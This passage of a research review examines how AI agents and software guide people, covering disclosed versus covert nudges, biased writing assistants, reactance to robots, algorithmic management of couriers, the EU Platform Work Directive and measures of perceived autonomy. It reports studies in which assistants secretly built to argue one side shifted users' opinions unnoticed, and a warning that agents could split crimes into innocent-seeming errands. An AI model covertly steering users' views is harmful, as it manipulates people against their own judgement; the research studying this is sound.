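Researchers have tested how much covertness matters by telling people that someone is steering them. They have mostly studied nudges, which change how a choice is presented without removing any options or changing their price. The most common nudge is a default, an option that someone else has selected in advance. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote in 2009 that nudges "work best in the dark". If so, an agent that disclosed its guidance would lose much of its influence.

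*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 results from 23 publications with 15,855 people. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. Bruns and colleagues call this effect medium-sized, but it is small by the usual standards. Two corrections for unpublished studies reduced it to about zero, while a third raised it to 0.40, and it was not significant in the studies that included a group without any nudge. The safest conclusion is that disclosure doesn't noticeably weaken nudges. Disclosure also had no reliable effect on people's perceptions, such as how satisfied they were or how threatened they felt.

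Some people may even comply more when they know they are being guided. In *Nudging* (2023), an experiment with 623 people, only those who took their time to decide were more likely to keep the default when the researchers disclosed it. This suggests that some people thought about the disclosure and treated the default as advice.

People also expect to mind nudges more than they do. Earlier research had shown that laypeople expect nudges to harm autonomy. In *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2021) asked people to volunteer for a longer questionnaire. Those they actually nudged reported no loss of autonomy, whether or not they got an explanation. The same researchers had already studied the disclosure of nudges with 905 people in *The influence of nudge transparency on the experience of autonomy*. According to Michaelsen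 (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, disclosure did not change how autonomous people felt in that study either.

Many of these experiments barely changed what people knew, so they are weak evidence that covertness makes no difference to autonomy. Michaelsen argues that to protect people from manipulation, a disclosure must at least reveal that something is trying to influence them and in which direction. Some disclosures leave this out, and people often miss the ones that include it. In several studies, about half of participants or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about what the disclosure had said.

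People often notice nudges that haven't been disclosed. In an experiment by van Rookhuijzen and colleagues, about a third of people noticed the default without being told, and almost 60% noticed it when a message pointed it out, so the message informed only about 27 people in every 100. If knowing about a nudge lowered a person's feeling of autonomy by 0.4 standard deviations, comparing the two groups would show a drop of only about 0.11 standard deviations (0.27 × 0.4). Most experiments are too small to detect that.

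Disclosures can themselves persuade people. Michaelsen describes a study by Paunov and colleagues in which the disclosure seemed to affect behaviour more than the default it disclosed. Disclosure can also weaken a default. In an experiment by Gråd and colleagues, the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50% when they knew about the default.

The timing of disclosure may matter more than these averages suggest. In some studies, people thought worse of whoever had set a nudge when they learned about it afterwards. Other studies found no such harm when people were told in advance. If an agent guides people without telling them, they can only find out afterwards, if at all.

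Designers can't easily justify hiding guidance by saying that disclosure would make it less effective. But 103 of the 117 results that Bruns and colleagues pooled concern defaults, and only two of the studies took place in the field. A default works partly because people don't bother to change it, whereas a detour works only if the person infers something from it. An agent that announced its detours might therefore lose more influence than a disclosed default does, or gain some because people would know what to look for.

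### Writing assistants that shift opinions

Writing assistants provide the best evidence that an AI system can steer people while they feel they are making up their own minds. These assistants suggest how a sentence might continue, and the writer can accept or ignore the suggestion.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Whenever a writer paused, the assistant suggested text, one letter at a time. Another 500 people then judged what opinion each sentence expressed.

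People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good as people who wrote alone, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Laziness explains only part of this. Writers wrote 63% of their sentences without help and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant. The effect was largest among people who finished quickly, but it was still clear among those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences.

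Their opinions also shifted, by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction. In a later survey, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

Few people noticed that the assistant was biased. Only 10% of people whose assistant agreed with them said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those whose assistant disagreed. But people were less likely to think the assistant had influenced them when it pushed them away from their own opinion. About 20% of them thought it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about 34% of people whose assistant agreed with them.

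The researchers made the assistant far more one-sided than most products and tested one topic in one short session. They also did not ask for opinions beforehand, although random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much at the start. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports a larger follow-up from March 2026 by the information scientist Mor Naaman and colleagues. More than 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Those with a biased assistant, including people who accepted none of its suggestions, moved almost half a point towards its position on a five-point scale. About three-quarters of the people with an assistant called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

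Naaman told Scientific American that people's attitudes still shifted when the team warned them before the task, or told them afterwards, that the AI was biased. Disclosure fared worse here than in the experiments on nudges. People can untick a default they know about, but knowing that an assistant is biased gives them no simple way to remove its influence from their opinions. They would have to remember what they thought before using it, and they may never have thought about the subject. As a precaution, Naaman writes down some thoughts before turning to AI.

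These findings weaken Nakahashi and Yamada's main argument, that implicit guidance preserves autonomy because the person discards the poor plan herself. The writers also made the final choice themselves when they decided which words to type or accept. One explanation the 2023 researchers consider is that people infer their opinions partly from what they have just written. If so, taking part doesn't protect people from influence and may be why it lasts.

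There are still good reasons to treat the agent in the maze differently from the assistant. The agent's detour reveals something true about where it is going, and the person soon finds out whether the plan worked. The assistant presented one side of a question as if it were ordinary help, and its users got no such feedback. The agent and the person also shared a goal, since they could succeed only together. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) argues that detecting influence isn't enough to identify manipulation, and that researchers also need to ask whose interests the influence serves. Under Susser and colleagues' stricter definition, which concerns hidden influence, good intentions alone would not clear the agent.

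Ratings are a poor way to tell which kind of influence an agent has on people. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency during continuous action* describes an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which people moved a dot to a goal with two keys. In one version, a computer secretly ignored any key press that would have moved the dot away from the goal. People performed better and felt more in control of the dot, even though they controlled less of its movement. An agent that improves people's results could earn high ratings for initiative in the same way.

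Some people accept an influence even when they know about it and dislike part of what it does. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote about politics with and without AI, and 11,091 others said what they thought of the writers. With AI, the writers came across as more opinionated, more competent and more privileged. The writers objected to many of these distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even after learning about them. When the researchers adjusted the AI to distort less, writers accepted its text less often. Perhaps they decided that better prose was worth the distortion, or perhaps they didn't want to rewrite text that was already there. A single choice can't distinguish these explanations, so a good test of implicit guidance would let people choose again.

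### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could settle much of this in the same maze by giving every agent a display of the same size and making each one give way equally readily when the person heads for the other target. The agents would then differ only in how they convey the best target, one by a detour and the other by a message.

Half of the people with each agent would learn its purpose before playing. Those with the implicit agent might read: "This agent sometimes takes a longer path to steer you towards the target it has calculated to be better." This message discloses both the influence and its aim, as Michaelsen recommends. A question at the end would check that people had understood it, and the researchers would ask the others an equally demanding question so that the check didn't exclude more people from one group. Each person could be in only one group, because people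 can't forget the message on demand. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups, the researchers would need about 16 ÷ 0.3² ≈ 180 people in each.

In the last few mazes, the agent would steer everyone towards a target that is worse for them but earns the agent's owner a bonus. Afterwards the researchers would explain everything, repeat the question about initiative, and let people choose an agent for another round with real money at stake.

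| Result | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| People who know what the detour is for still feel more initiative than people who get a message, and they choose the detour agent again | Showing respects autonomy better than telling |
| The advantage of the detour appears only among people who don't know its purpose | People felt free because they hadn't noticed the steering |
| The detour has no advantage once the displays match and both agents give way | The 2021 ratings reflected the explicit agent's design |
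| People follow the detour to the worse target and rate their initiative just as highly | The rating can't detect steering against a person's interests |

The last result could occur with any of the others. The experiments with writing assistants make it quite likely, unless people in the maze can see for themselves that they have caught the wrong target.

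## Does it matter that a machine gives the directions?

A courier might mind the message "take the next job" less from a dispatch app than from a human dispatcher, because the app has no will to impose on her and can't look down on her for obeying. But the app's orders might also feel worse, because she can't tell it that she has a sick child at home and hope for an exception, and she can't shame it or get it sacked.

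Both expectations could be right. Barlas found no difference between a robot's and a human's instructions to press a key, but pressing a key gives people little reason to resent the motive behind the instruction or to want an excuse for following it.

### Machines with faces

If people resent orders because someone is imposing their will on them, a machine should provoke more reactance the more it resembles a person. Researchers test this by adding social cues, such as a face or a voice, to the same advice.

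Roubroeks, Ham and Midden reported in *The Dominant Robot* (2010) that threatening robots provoked reactance, especially when the robot's goals conflicted with the person's. They then ran an online experiment in which people read advice about saving energy with a washing machine. Some saw only text, others also saw a still picture of a robot, and others a short film of it. Both groups that saw the robot felt more reactance than the text-only group.

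*The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots on psychological reactance* (2018), by Ghazali and colleagues, compared three agents in a laboratory. One was not a robot, one was a robot with a human-like face that spoke and blinked, and one was a robot that also moved its head, changed its expression and varied its tone of voice. Reactance was higher when the agent had more social cues, particularly among people who felt involved in the task.

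Cox and colleagues cite an experiment by Ghazali and others with the opposite result, in which commands about diet provoked more reactance as text than when they came from a robot with non-verbal cues. Cox and colleagues suggest that the effect may depend on the subject of the advice, but the cues themselves may also explain it. A picture beside a washing-machine tip only shows the reader who is giving the order, while a robot can soften the order with a sympathetic tilt of the head or sharpen it with a frown. Counting cues therefore misses whether they soften or sharpen the order.

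None of these experiments included a human adviser, so they show how people respond to more or less human-like machines. Babel and colleagues (2024) cite research in which people said they would rather follow a command from a human than the same command from a robot. People may therefore resent a human-like source more and still obey it more.

### Working beside something that could act

An agent can affect a person's sense of agency without giving any orders. In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency* (Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), 30 people watched a balloon inflate towards a pin on a screen. They lost points for stopping it, more points for stopping it early, and the most if it burst. They played some rounds alone. In others, a small robot called Cozmo could also stop the balloon, and when it did, the person lost nothing. After each round,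 people rated from 1 to 8 how much control they had felt over the points they lost.

When people stopped the balloon themselves, they felt slightly less control if the robot Cozmo could have stopped it (6.23) than if they were alone (6.50), even though they lost fewer points with Cozmo there.

Another 30 people played with an old air pump that sometimes broke down, which stopped the balloon just as Cozmo had. Their ratings of control were almost the same as with a new pump (5.72 against 5.82). In a third experiment, a human partner reduced people's sense of control about as much as Cozmo did. Ciardo and colleagues conclude that people treated the robot as something with intentions, and that thinking about what it might do interfered with planning their own move.

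The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The gap was 0.10 points with the pump and 0.27 with the robot, and with 30 people in each experiment, chance could account for much of that difference. The human partner also behaved much like a machine. Participants could see only the partner's hand, which pressed the key when the researchers signaled through headphones.

Other experiments suggest that people feel *more* responsible when they work with a machine. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), 302 people considered a case of discrimination in processing bank loans. They rated their own responsibility at 47.8 out of 100 when their teammate was an AI system and 40.8 when it was a human. In a further experiment, people judging someone else's responsibility saw a worker as more autonomous with an AI teammate, which may explain the difference. Perhaps they thought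 of the AI as a tool and of the human teammate as another decision-maker. These results don't contradict Ciardo's, because those players rated their control seconds after each move, while people in the bank experiment were judging blame.

People may also feel threatened by how independently a system acts. Oh, Nah and Yang, in *How Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence Technology and User Agency Influence AI Perceptions*, surveyed 297 people about AI applications they already used. Those who thought their applications acted more autonomously felt a greater threat to their freedom and more reactance. They also found the applications more personalized, which cancelled out the damage that reactance did to their attitudes, so they seemed to think the threat was worth putting up with. The threat rose more steeply with perceived autonomy among people who felt more agency, as Brehm's theory would predict,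 since they had more freedom to lose. Because the survey was done at one point in time, it can't show the direction of cause. People who already felt threatened by an application may have been quicker to see it as autonomous.

### The same message from a person and from software

Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, compared human and AI supervisors more directly. In their third experiment, 117 participants recruited through a university worked in groups over a video call to think of themes for an amusement park. They believed that either a research assistant or an AI system was watching. After a few minutes, every group got a written message saying it wasn't producing enough ideas. The "AI" was an ordinary video-call account set up by the researchers, so the supervision was the same apart from its label.

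People who thought an AI system was watching rated their autonomy at 3.91 out of 7, compared with 4.61 for those who thought a human was. The AI group also came up with fewer ideas when working alone afterwards, averaging 6.2 compared with 7.7. In an earlier version with 157 students, 31% of those with the AI supervisor criticized the surveillance when asked for feedback, compared with 7% of those with the human. The research assistant gave the message aloud in that version, which may have made it gentler.

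Schlund and Zitek think people expect an algorithm to misread them and ignore their circumstances, so they feel they have less room to behave naturally. One student complained that people were just trying to think of ideas when the AI monitor "went off". But lower perceived autonomy didn't explain why students came up with fewer ideas under the AI monitor. They may have cared less about impressing a computer.

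In *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024) found that people followed moral advice from an AI supervisor less than advice from a human one because they worried less about how the AI would judge them. They followed its advice more when it seemed more human. This fits the expectation that orders from a machine feel less threatening, but it may be a drawback for a company that wants obedience.

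People also resist bad orders from software slightly more. In an online experiment, 491 people played an HR officer who had to recommend a pay cut for a single parent. They first suggested a figure. Their supervisor, either a human or an AI program, then told them to cut the salary by $4,151 because single parents take more days off. The researchers measured obedience as

(final cut − first suggestion) ÷ (ordered cut − first suggestion)

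On a scale from 0 (the officer ignored the order) to 1 (full obedience), the average was 0.31 with the human supervisor and 0.24 with the AI. In both versions the supervisor decided the officer's appraisals, promotions and pay rises, so the difference came from the kind of supervisor. It is small, and both averages are closer to 0 than to 1.

The gap between human and AI supervisors may shrink when people do real work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. Workers with AI managers did not differ significantly from those with human managers in performance, motivation, sense of fairness or willingness to work for the manager again. But in a survey for the same study, people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. Some of this disapproval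 may therefore be a reaction to the idea of an AI boss rather than to working for one. The experiment was a mild test, though, because the job was short and workers on Mechanical Turk can easily leave a manager they dislike.

### How directions become pressure at work

Couriers, taxi drivers and warehouse workers often can't leave so easily. Four things about their situation can make a suggestion more like an order.

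One is a *sanction for refusing*. In 2015 Min Kyung Lee and colleagues reported that Uber and Lyft tracked the share of ride requests each driver accepted. Drivers had to keep that share high, so some switched the app off for a while to avoid unwanted requests without the app recording a refusal.

Another is *opaque scoring*. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who used AI at work. Five of them, including two crew members at a restaurant or shop chain, worked under systems that allocated tasks or made recommendations they were expected to follow. One crew member had noticed that the same colleague was always assigned to the bar and suspected that this depended on who was "faster or better", but had no way to find out. Explaining a single shift's assignments wouldn't have helped, because the complaint was about a pattern over many shifts.

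Workers also worry about being judged out of context. Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, surveyed 435 European online workers three times and argue that this concern helps determine whether people comply with surveillance, adapt to it or resist it. The concern resembles the fear of being misread that Schlund and Zitek describe. In a warehouse study that Lee and colleagues cite, workers played "work games" that undermined the company's measurements while appearing to comply. Good scores may therefore be weak evidence that workers accept the directions.

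Sanctions are more serious for workers who depend on the income. The sociologist Juliet Schor and colleagues found in 2020 that people who needed platform work to pay their basic expenses were less satisfied with it than people who used it to top up other earnings. Both groups did the same jobs through the same apps, so the software alone can't explain the difference.

Finally, there may be *nobody to appeal to*. Lee and colleagues found that the systems replaced conversations in which workers used to ask questions and negotiate exceptions. One crew member said, "I miss the connections I had with managers". Employees who relay a system's decisions can be as powerless. Bankers in the study had to explain automated loan refusals that they didn't understand. One remembered telling a customer, "I don't know man, I'm sorry."

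People can feel pressure to follow a system's recommendation even when there is no penalty for rejecting it. A recruiting director in the study could accept the recommendation without explanation but had to justify rejecting it to colleagues, so that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". The five people in this group are too few to show how common the experience is, but the same pressure is plausible wherever a recommendation becomes the default.

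Managers have some of the same concerns. In 2025 the OECD published a survey of more than 6,000 firms in six countries about software that does managers' tasks. Managers said it often improved their decisions, but they also mentioned unclear accountability and difficulty following the software's reasoning. One of Lee and colleagues' interviewees, a supply chain analyst, thought the workers were the problem, since anyone who ignored the system "breaks everything for everyone else". That is a real reason to follow the system, but workers who can't see how their tasks fit together experience only the instruction.

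Companies that use similar software can also exert very different amounts of control. Kathleen Griesbach and colleagues studied American food-delivery platforms in 2019. All the platforms assigned and evaluated work by algorithm, but Instacart chose to use its software to control workers much more tightly than the others did.

### Agents that hire people and agents that join a team

Until recently, software that directed workers belonged to the company that paid them. AI agents can now find workers themselves. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes RentAHuman, a platform where agents advertise physical tasks such as taking a photograph, attending a meeting or tasting food. In February 2026 an agent offered work to anyone who would meet "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona at 19:30 with a cold Pepsi.

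A person who takes that job is under little pressure, since she can ignore the advert and probably doesn't depend on Pepsi deliveries for her income. But she may know almost nothing about who is directing her. David instructs the agent, which then instructs her within limits set by a developer. Krook warns that an agent could split a crime into errands so that none of the people doing them knows about the crime. The agent can't be guilty, because the law treats it as software, and its user might not have foreseen what it would do. Krook would make users and the people they hire strictly liable for commonly known risks, so the person delivering the Pepsi could be liable for her part in a plan she knew nothing about.

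RentAHuman is a small example with unclear funding, and some users call it a scam. The San Francisco shop workers whom the agent Luna hired are in a more ordinary position, because their formal employer is a company they can complain to or sue.

Office workers can be cautious about an agent even when it has no power to punish them. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that over 20 teams at a large technology company had added to their group chats. It could file bugs and schedule meetings without being asked, and it sometimes suggested that people take a heated discussion elsewhere. Interviews with 17 people from 11 of the teams found that staff thought the agent should gradually earn the freedom to act on its own. The agent also misunderstood unwritten rules about how the teams worked.

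Every member of these teams had to consent before the agent joined. People could limit who received private messages from it, and they could hide any message or document from it with a tag. Coercion is therefore unlikely to explain their caution. They seem to have treated the agent much like a new colleague who hasn't yet shown good judgement. Some of the researchers had built the agent, though a separate group ran the interviews. All the teams had chosen to use it, and staff whose employer imposed such an agent would probably be less patient.

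### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The European Union adopted a directive on platform work in 2024 that covers people who work through digital labour platforms, such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers. It addresses three of the four sources of pressure fairly directly. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms may not use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers they employ or endanger their health. They must tell workers which automated systems they use and what those systems take into account, and they may not process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations. A worker can ask for an explanation of an automated decision and for a human to review it, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Most of these rules also protect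 self-employed workers.

The directive does less to reduce workers' dependence on the income. It requires countries to presume that a worker is an employee when the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls her, unless the platform can prove otherwise. As an employee, she gains rights such as a minimum wage, which make a lost job or a bad week less disastrous, but she may need the work just as much.

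A courier's protection depends on her country's law. If her government has missed the directive's deadline, national courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but she generally can't sue a private platform on the basis of the directive alone. The directive may not cover the van driver from the first section, who works for an ordinary employer. It also may not cover many of the EU workers whose shifts or tasks are set by software, because most of them don't work through platforms.

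The rule that a human must make the decision to close an account is based on the assumption that a human decision is better for the worker. This may be true if the human can find out what happened and overrule the software, and the directive requires platforms to give the people overseeing their systems the authority to do so. But if a reviewer has forty cases an hour and approves them all, the courier gains little from the review except a person to blame.

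### How much comes from the machine

Schlund and Zitek's last experiment gives the best estimate of how much people's sense of autonomy depends on the machine and how much on what it is used for. They asked 814 Americans to imagine selling products by telephone for a company that analysed a sample of their calls. Either a human or an algorithm analysed the calls, either to evaluate the sellers' performance or to give them feedback to help them develop. The table shows how much autonomy people expected to feel, on a seven-point scale.

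| Purpose of the analysis | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating performance | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| Giving developmental feedback | 3.18 | 3.03 |

The algorithm reduced autonomy by 0.36 points when the purpose was evaluation. When the purpose was feedback, people felt slightly freer with the algorithm, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Averaged over the table, autonomy differed by about 0.4 points between purposes and about 0.1 between sources.

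This helps to explain why *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) seems to contradict Schlund and Zitek's results. In five experiments, people accepted tracking at work more readily when it involved only technology, because they worried less about negative judgement and so felt more autonomous. Raveendhran and Fast argue that employees mind tracking less when it feels like feedback than when it feels like surveillance. A courier may prefer to learn from an app that she brakes too hard, but want a supervisor to decide whether to dock her pay for it.

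The machine still matters. Schlund and Zitek's participants felt less autonomous under the AI even though the amusement park was fictional and they couldn't be sacked. The estimate from the telephone experiment also comes from people who imagined a job, and they may underestimate how much losing pay would bother them. But evidence from platforms suggests that the machine isn't the main problem, because complaints differ between companies with similar software, and people who depend on an app feel differently from people who don't.

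Replacing a dispatcher with software can also make the same rule harsher. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company deducts €20 when a courier refuses a job. A human dispatcher forgets some refusals and forgives others, and so applies the deduction to one in five. On average, a refusal costs the courier

0.2 × €20 = €4

Software that records every refusal and makes no exceptions raises the courier's average cost of refusing from €4 to €20, even though the instruction and the written rule stay the same. The company could undo this by lowering the deduction to €4 or by giving someone the power to waive it.

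## Measuring perceived autonomy together with task performance

A company that replaces a dispatcher with software will know within a week whether its parcels arrive sooner, but it may never learn whether its couriers feel pushed around. If it looks at only one of these results, it can easily choose the wrong software. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment by Collier and others in which people did better at a grasping task with a more autonomous robot but felt less agency, so measuring performance alone would have made that robot look like an improvement.

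Most companies already count deliveries, but perceived autonomy is harder to measure. Researchers have several kinds of instrument for it. The table gives an example of each, along with two things that the example can't distinguish.

| Instrument | Example | What it can't tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Single question | Did you feel that you had the initiative? | Leading the work and doing it willingly |
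| Need-satisfaction scale | "When I use __, I feel like I am in control" | Having the controls and endorsing the action |
| Threat-to-freedom statements | "The message tried to pressure me" | No pressure and pressure that nobody noticed |
| Sense-of-agency scale | Ratings of control, free will and responsibility | Choosing an action and merely answering for it |
| Behaviour | How often people override the agent | Agreement and resignation |

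### Questionnaires

A single question takes seconds to answer, so researchers can ask it after every task. The drawback is that chance has a large influence on any one answer. Yang and colleagues' questionnaire about household robots gives an idea of how large. They asked people how much control, intention, free will, decision making and responsibility they would have, and how predictable the results would be. The six answers had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.847. Alpha measures how consistent a set of answers is, and it depends on the number of questions (k) and the average correlation between them (r):

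alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

An alpha of 0.847 across six questions implies an average correlation of about 0.48 between them. If the questions are equally good, one of them alone would have a reliability of 0.48, so about half of the variation in its answers would be noise. Noise makes the gap between two versions of an agent look smaller. A true gap of 0.5 standard deviations would look like 0.46 with all six questions and 0.35 with one, so researchers who asked only one would need about 1.8 times as many people to detect it.

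Adding questions to a scale helps only if they all concern the same thing. A courier may predict exactly what a strict dispatch app will order next and feel responsible for the parcels without having decided anything. Her average over the six questions could stay the same even if she lost all say in her work. Researchers who use such a scale should therefore report the answer to each question as well as the average.

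Moradbakhti, Leichtmann and Mara (2024), in *Development and Validation of a Basic Psychological Needs Scale for Technology Use*, wrote a questionnaire, based on self-determination theory, for use with almost any technology. They started with 85 statements, cut them to 24 after ten interviews, and ended with 12, of which three concern autonomy. They tested the scale on 821 people with a banking chatbot, an exoskeleton for factory work, a voice assistant in a virtual-reality game, and a care robot. The people in the chatbot and care robot studies, 70% of the total, had only watched videos, so they rated "when I use" statements about technology they had never used.

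The wording of the autonomy statements fits the theory imperfectly. A driver who gladly follows her navigation app's directions could honestly disagree with "When I use __, I can act independently". Another statement, about being in control, is closer to perceived controllability. The third, about being able to "perform actions in the way I want to", comes nearest to willingness. None of them covers whether a person endorses her reasons for acting.

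The autonomy scores also rise with people's general opinion of the product. In the chatbot study, they correlated at .68 with how useful people expected the chatbot to be and at .59 with how easily people thought they could get it to do what they wanted. Moradbakhti and colleagues suggest that this is partly because people filled in all the questionnaires in one sitting. If so, making an agent more accurate could raise its autonomy score without giving people any more freedom.

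Comparing different products is riskier still. The care robot averaged 3.66 out of 5 for autonomy and the banking chatbot 2.70. Moradbakhti and colleagues found that the statements relate to the underlying need in much the same way in both studies, but they did not find that people start from the same baseline. The gap of almost a point could come from differences in the technologies, the questionnaire languages, or the respondents. The scale is safer for comparing two versions of one agent.

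Statements about threats to freedom are better at detecting open pressure. Cox and colleagues asked people to rate the chatbot's message, which doesn't work for an agent that guides people only through its movements. Researchers who compare the two kinds of guidance have to rewrite the statements to be about "the agent" and use the same wording for every version.

Cox and colleagues also asked whether the message had made people feel guilty or ashamed. People rated the direct chatbot as much more threatening than the polite one, but reported only slightly more guilt (2.29 against 2.10 out of 7). Guilt is also a form of pressure, so a study of an agent that nags or expresses disappointment should measure it.

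Other researchers measure parts of autonomy separately, as Chen and colleagues did with their questions about lost autonomy and lost personal control. Jiaxin An (2025), in *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction*, plans to adapt existing scales for older people who use AI agents. An's draft questions cover whether people can direct the conversation, change the settings, get help towards their own health goals, and feel comfortable with the agent's wider social effects. With separate scores, a designer can see what to fix. For example, if people can change the settings but can't direct the conversation, adding more settings won't help.

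### Records of what people do

An agent can also record how often people override it, refuse a task, or change their goal after a suggestion, and how long they take to respond. These records don't depend on memory or politeness, but totals can mislead. Suppose two couriers each receive 100 instructions, 20 of which the researchers have deliberately made wrong. If each courier overrides 20 instructions, one may have rejected all the wrong ones while the other rejected only correct ones.

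| | Wrong instructions overridden | Right instructions overridden | Total overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| First courier | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 12 |
| Second courier | 2 of 20 (10%) | 10 of 80 (13%) | 12 |

Both couriers override 12 instructions, but only the first distinguishes good instructions from bad ones. Without the planted mistakes, the two would look equally independent to an employer. The record doesn't show why the first courier followed 12 wrong instructions. She may have missed the mistakes, or she may have noticed them and feared a penalty.

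Response times are ambiguous too. A courier who accepts a job within a second may trust the app or may have stopped reading. People usually respond more slowly to implicit guidance because they have to work out what the agent's movement means, so a slow response isn't a sign of reluctance. Intentional binding avoids this problem but works better for key presses than for choosing routes. Yang and colleagues add that recent research questions whether such indirect measures predict how people fare with a technology.

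Some resistance goes unrecorded. Sakib, Rayasam and Dey (2026), in *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little*, studied job applicants interviewed by AI systems that recorded their answers for later assessment. Applicants often resorted to workarounds and deception, and a system that tracked only refusals would have counted them as willing participants.

### Why results from robots are hard to combine

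Earlier research is hard to build on because studies use different instruments. In the published version of their review, Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026) examined 22 studies of how robots affect people's autonomy or sense of agency. Fifteen measured some form of autonomy, mostly with questionnaires based on self-determination theory. The other seven measured the sense of agency, five of them with intentional binding. None measured both, so these studies can't show whether a robot that weakens a person's sense of agency also makes her feel less autonomous.

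Even within these two groups, the researchers rarely measured the same thing. Only two studies used the same questionnaire, and four relied on a single question. In one study, autonomy meant that a child could tutor a pupil without outside help. The children had less autonomy with a robot pupil than with a human one, but under that definition this may mean only that robots are harder to teach.

Glawe and colleagues sorted the possible influences on autonomy and agency into five groups: how the robot adapts, how it communicates, how human it seems, how much contact people have with it, and differences between people. Results within each group varied too much to show a clear trend. For example, employees in Chinese hotels and tourism reported more autonomy in jobs that involved service robots, but elsewhere robots reduced autonomy in repetitive work. The jobs may really differ, or the studies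 may have asked different questions. Glawe and colleagues did not average the results because the studies were too different, and they did not grade the studies for quality, so the lack of a clear trend is not evidence that robots have no effect.

One of the studies, by Yu and others, shows that a questionnaire can detect pressure that involves no words. Pedestrians' sense of agency rose when an approaching delivery robot displayed its own predicted path, and fell when it displayed the path it predicted they would take. They felt pressure to follow that path even though nobody had told them to. By the definition used here, displaying it comes close to explicit guidance, although the robot's designers might have described it as information.

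### From the interface to a whole life

METUX, the framework that Glawe and colleagues applied to these studies, stands for Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience. Peters, Calvo and Ryan (2018) proposed it in *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience* because a technology can support a person's needs at one level while undermining them at another. The table applies the framework's six levels to an imaginary courier.

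| Level | What it covers | The courier's dispatch app |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Why she starts to use it | Her company makes her install it |
| Interface | Screens, sounds and controls | She can mute it and change the map |
| Task | What she does with it | She can choose which parcel to deliver first |
| Behaviour | The wider activity it serves | It sets the pace of her work |
| Life | Everything else she cares about | Late offers of work break up her evenings |
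| Society | People who don't use it | Pedestrians dodge hurried couriers |

If researchers asked her only about the controls and the order of the parcels, the app would score well. Peters and colleagues describe a game that satisfies a player so thoroughly at the lower levels of experience that she neglects her friends and feels less able to act on her values. A short test would show nothing wrong, because the harm comes from how much she enjoys the game.

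For the life level, Peters and colleagues offer statements such as "I spend more time on the technology than I feel I should". This compares what a person does with what she thinks she should do, so it's closer to measuring autonomy as endorsement than a statement about being in control would be. They also suggest measuring people's needs at the start and again after 3, 6 and 12 months.

Many questionnaires don't make clear which level they concern. Glawe and colleagues contrast "I am able to choose or change the order of tasks", which is plainly about the task, with "The service robot gives me various options and choices", which could refer to the buttons on the robot or to the work people do with it. None of the 22 studies used METUX, and only two sets of interviews dealt with people's lives over a longer period.

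Peters and colleagues acknowledge that the METUX scales are unfinished. *Technology evaluations are associated with psychological need satisfaction across different spheres* criticizes the first versions for failing to separate satisfied needs from frustrated ones, which affect people differently. Like a dull job, an app can leave a courier's need for autonomy unsatisfied without actively thwarting it. *Applying and validating the METUX model in Chinese higher education* found that the interface and task scales worked much better after revision.

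It's also uncertain how often the levels diverge. According to *Testing the METUX Model in Higher Education*, early data from Peters and colleagues showed that people whose needs were satisfied at the interface tended to be satisfied with the task too, and in turn with the technology's effect on their lives. If that held everywhere, measuring one level would be enough. *Identifying Factors of User Acceptance of a Drone-Based Medication Delivery* measured four levels and left out the life level as irrelevant. Leaving it out is defensible for an occasional delivery, but not for an app that plans somebody's working day.

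### Setting up the comparison

Suppose a designer uses a driving simulator to test the handover between the two vans from the first section, in which only the agent knows that roadworks have made one depot slow. The designer could proceed as follows.

1. *Build versions that differ only in the guidance.* In one, the screen displays the better depot. In another, the agent's van turns towards it early. The route planner, the map and the agent's readiness to give way stay the same.
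2. *Include a version without guidance.* Here the agent's van simply follows the driver's choice. Otherwise the designer can't tell whether implicit guidance raised people's autonomy or explicit guidance lowered it.
3. *Randomize the order.* Three versions have six possible orders, so with 60 drivers each order gets 10. Practice and tiredness then affect all the versions alike. The road layouts should also change, or drivers will remember the good depot.
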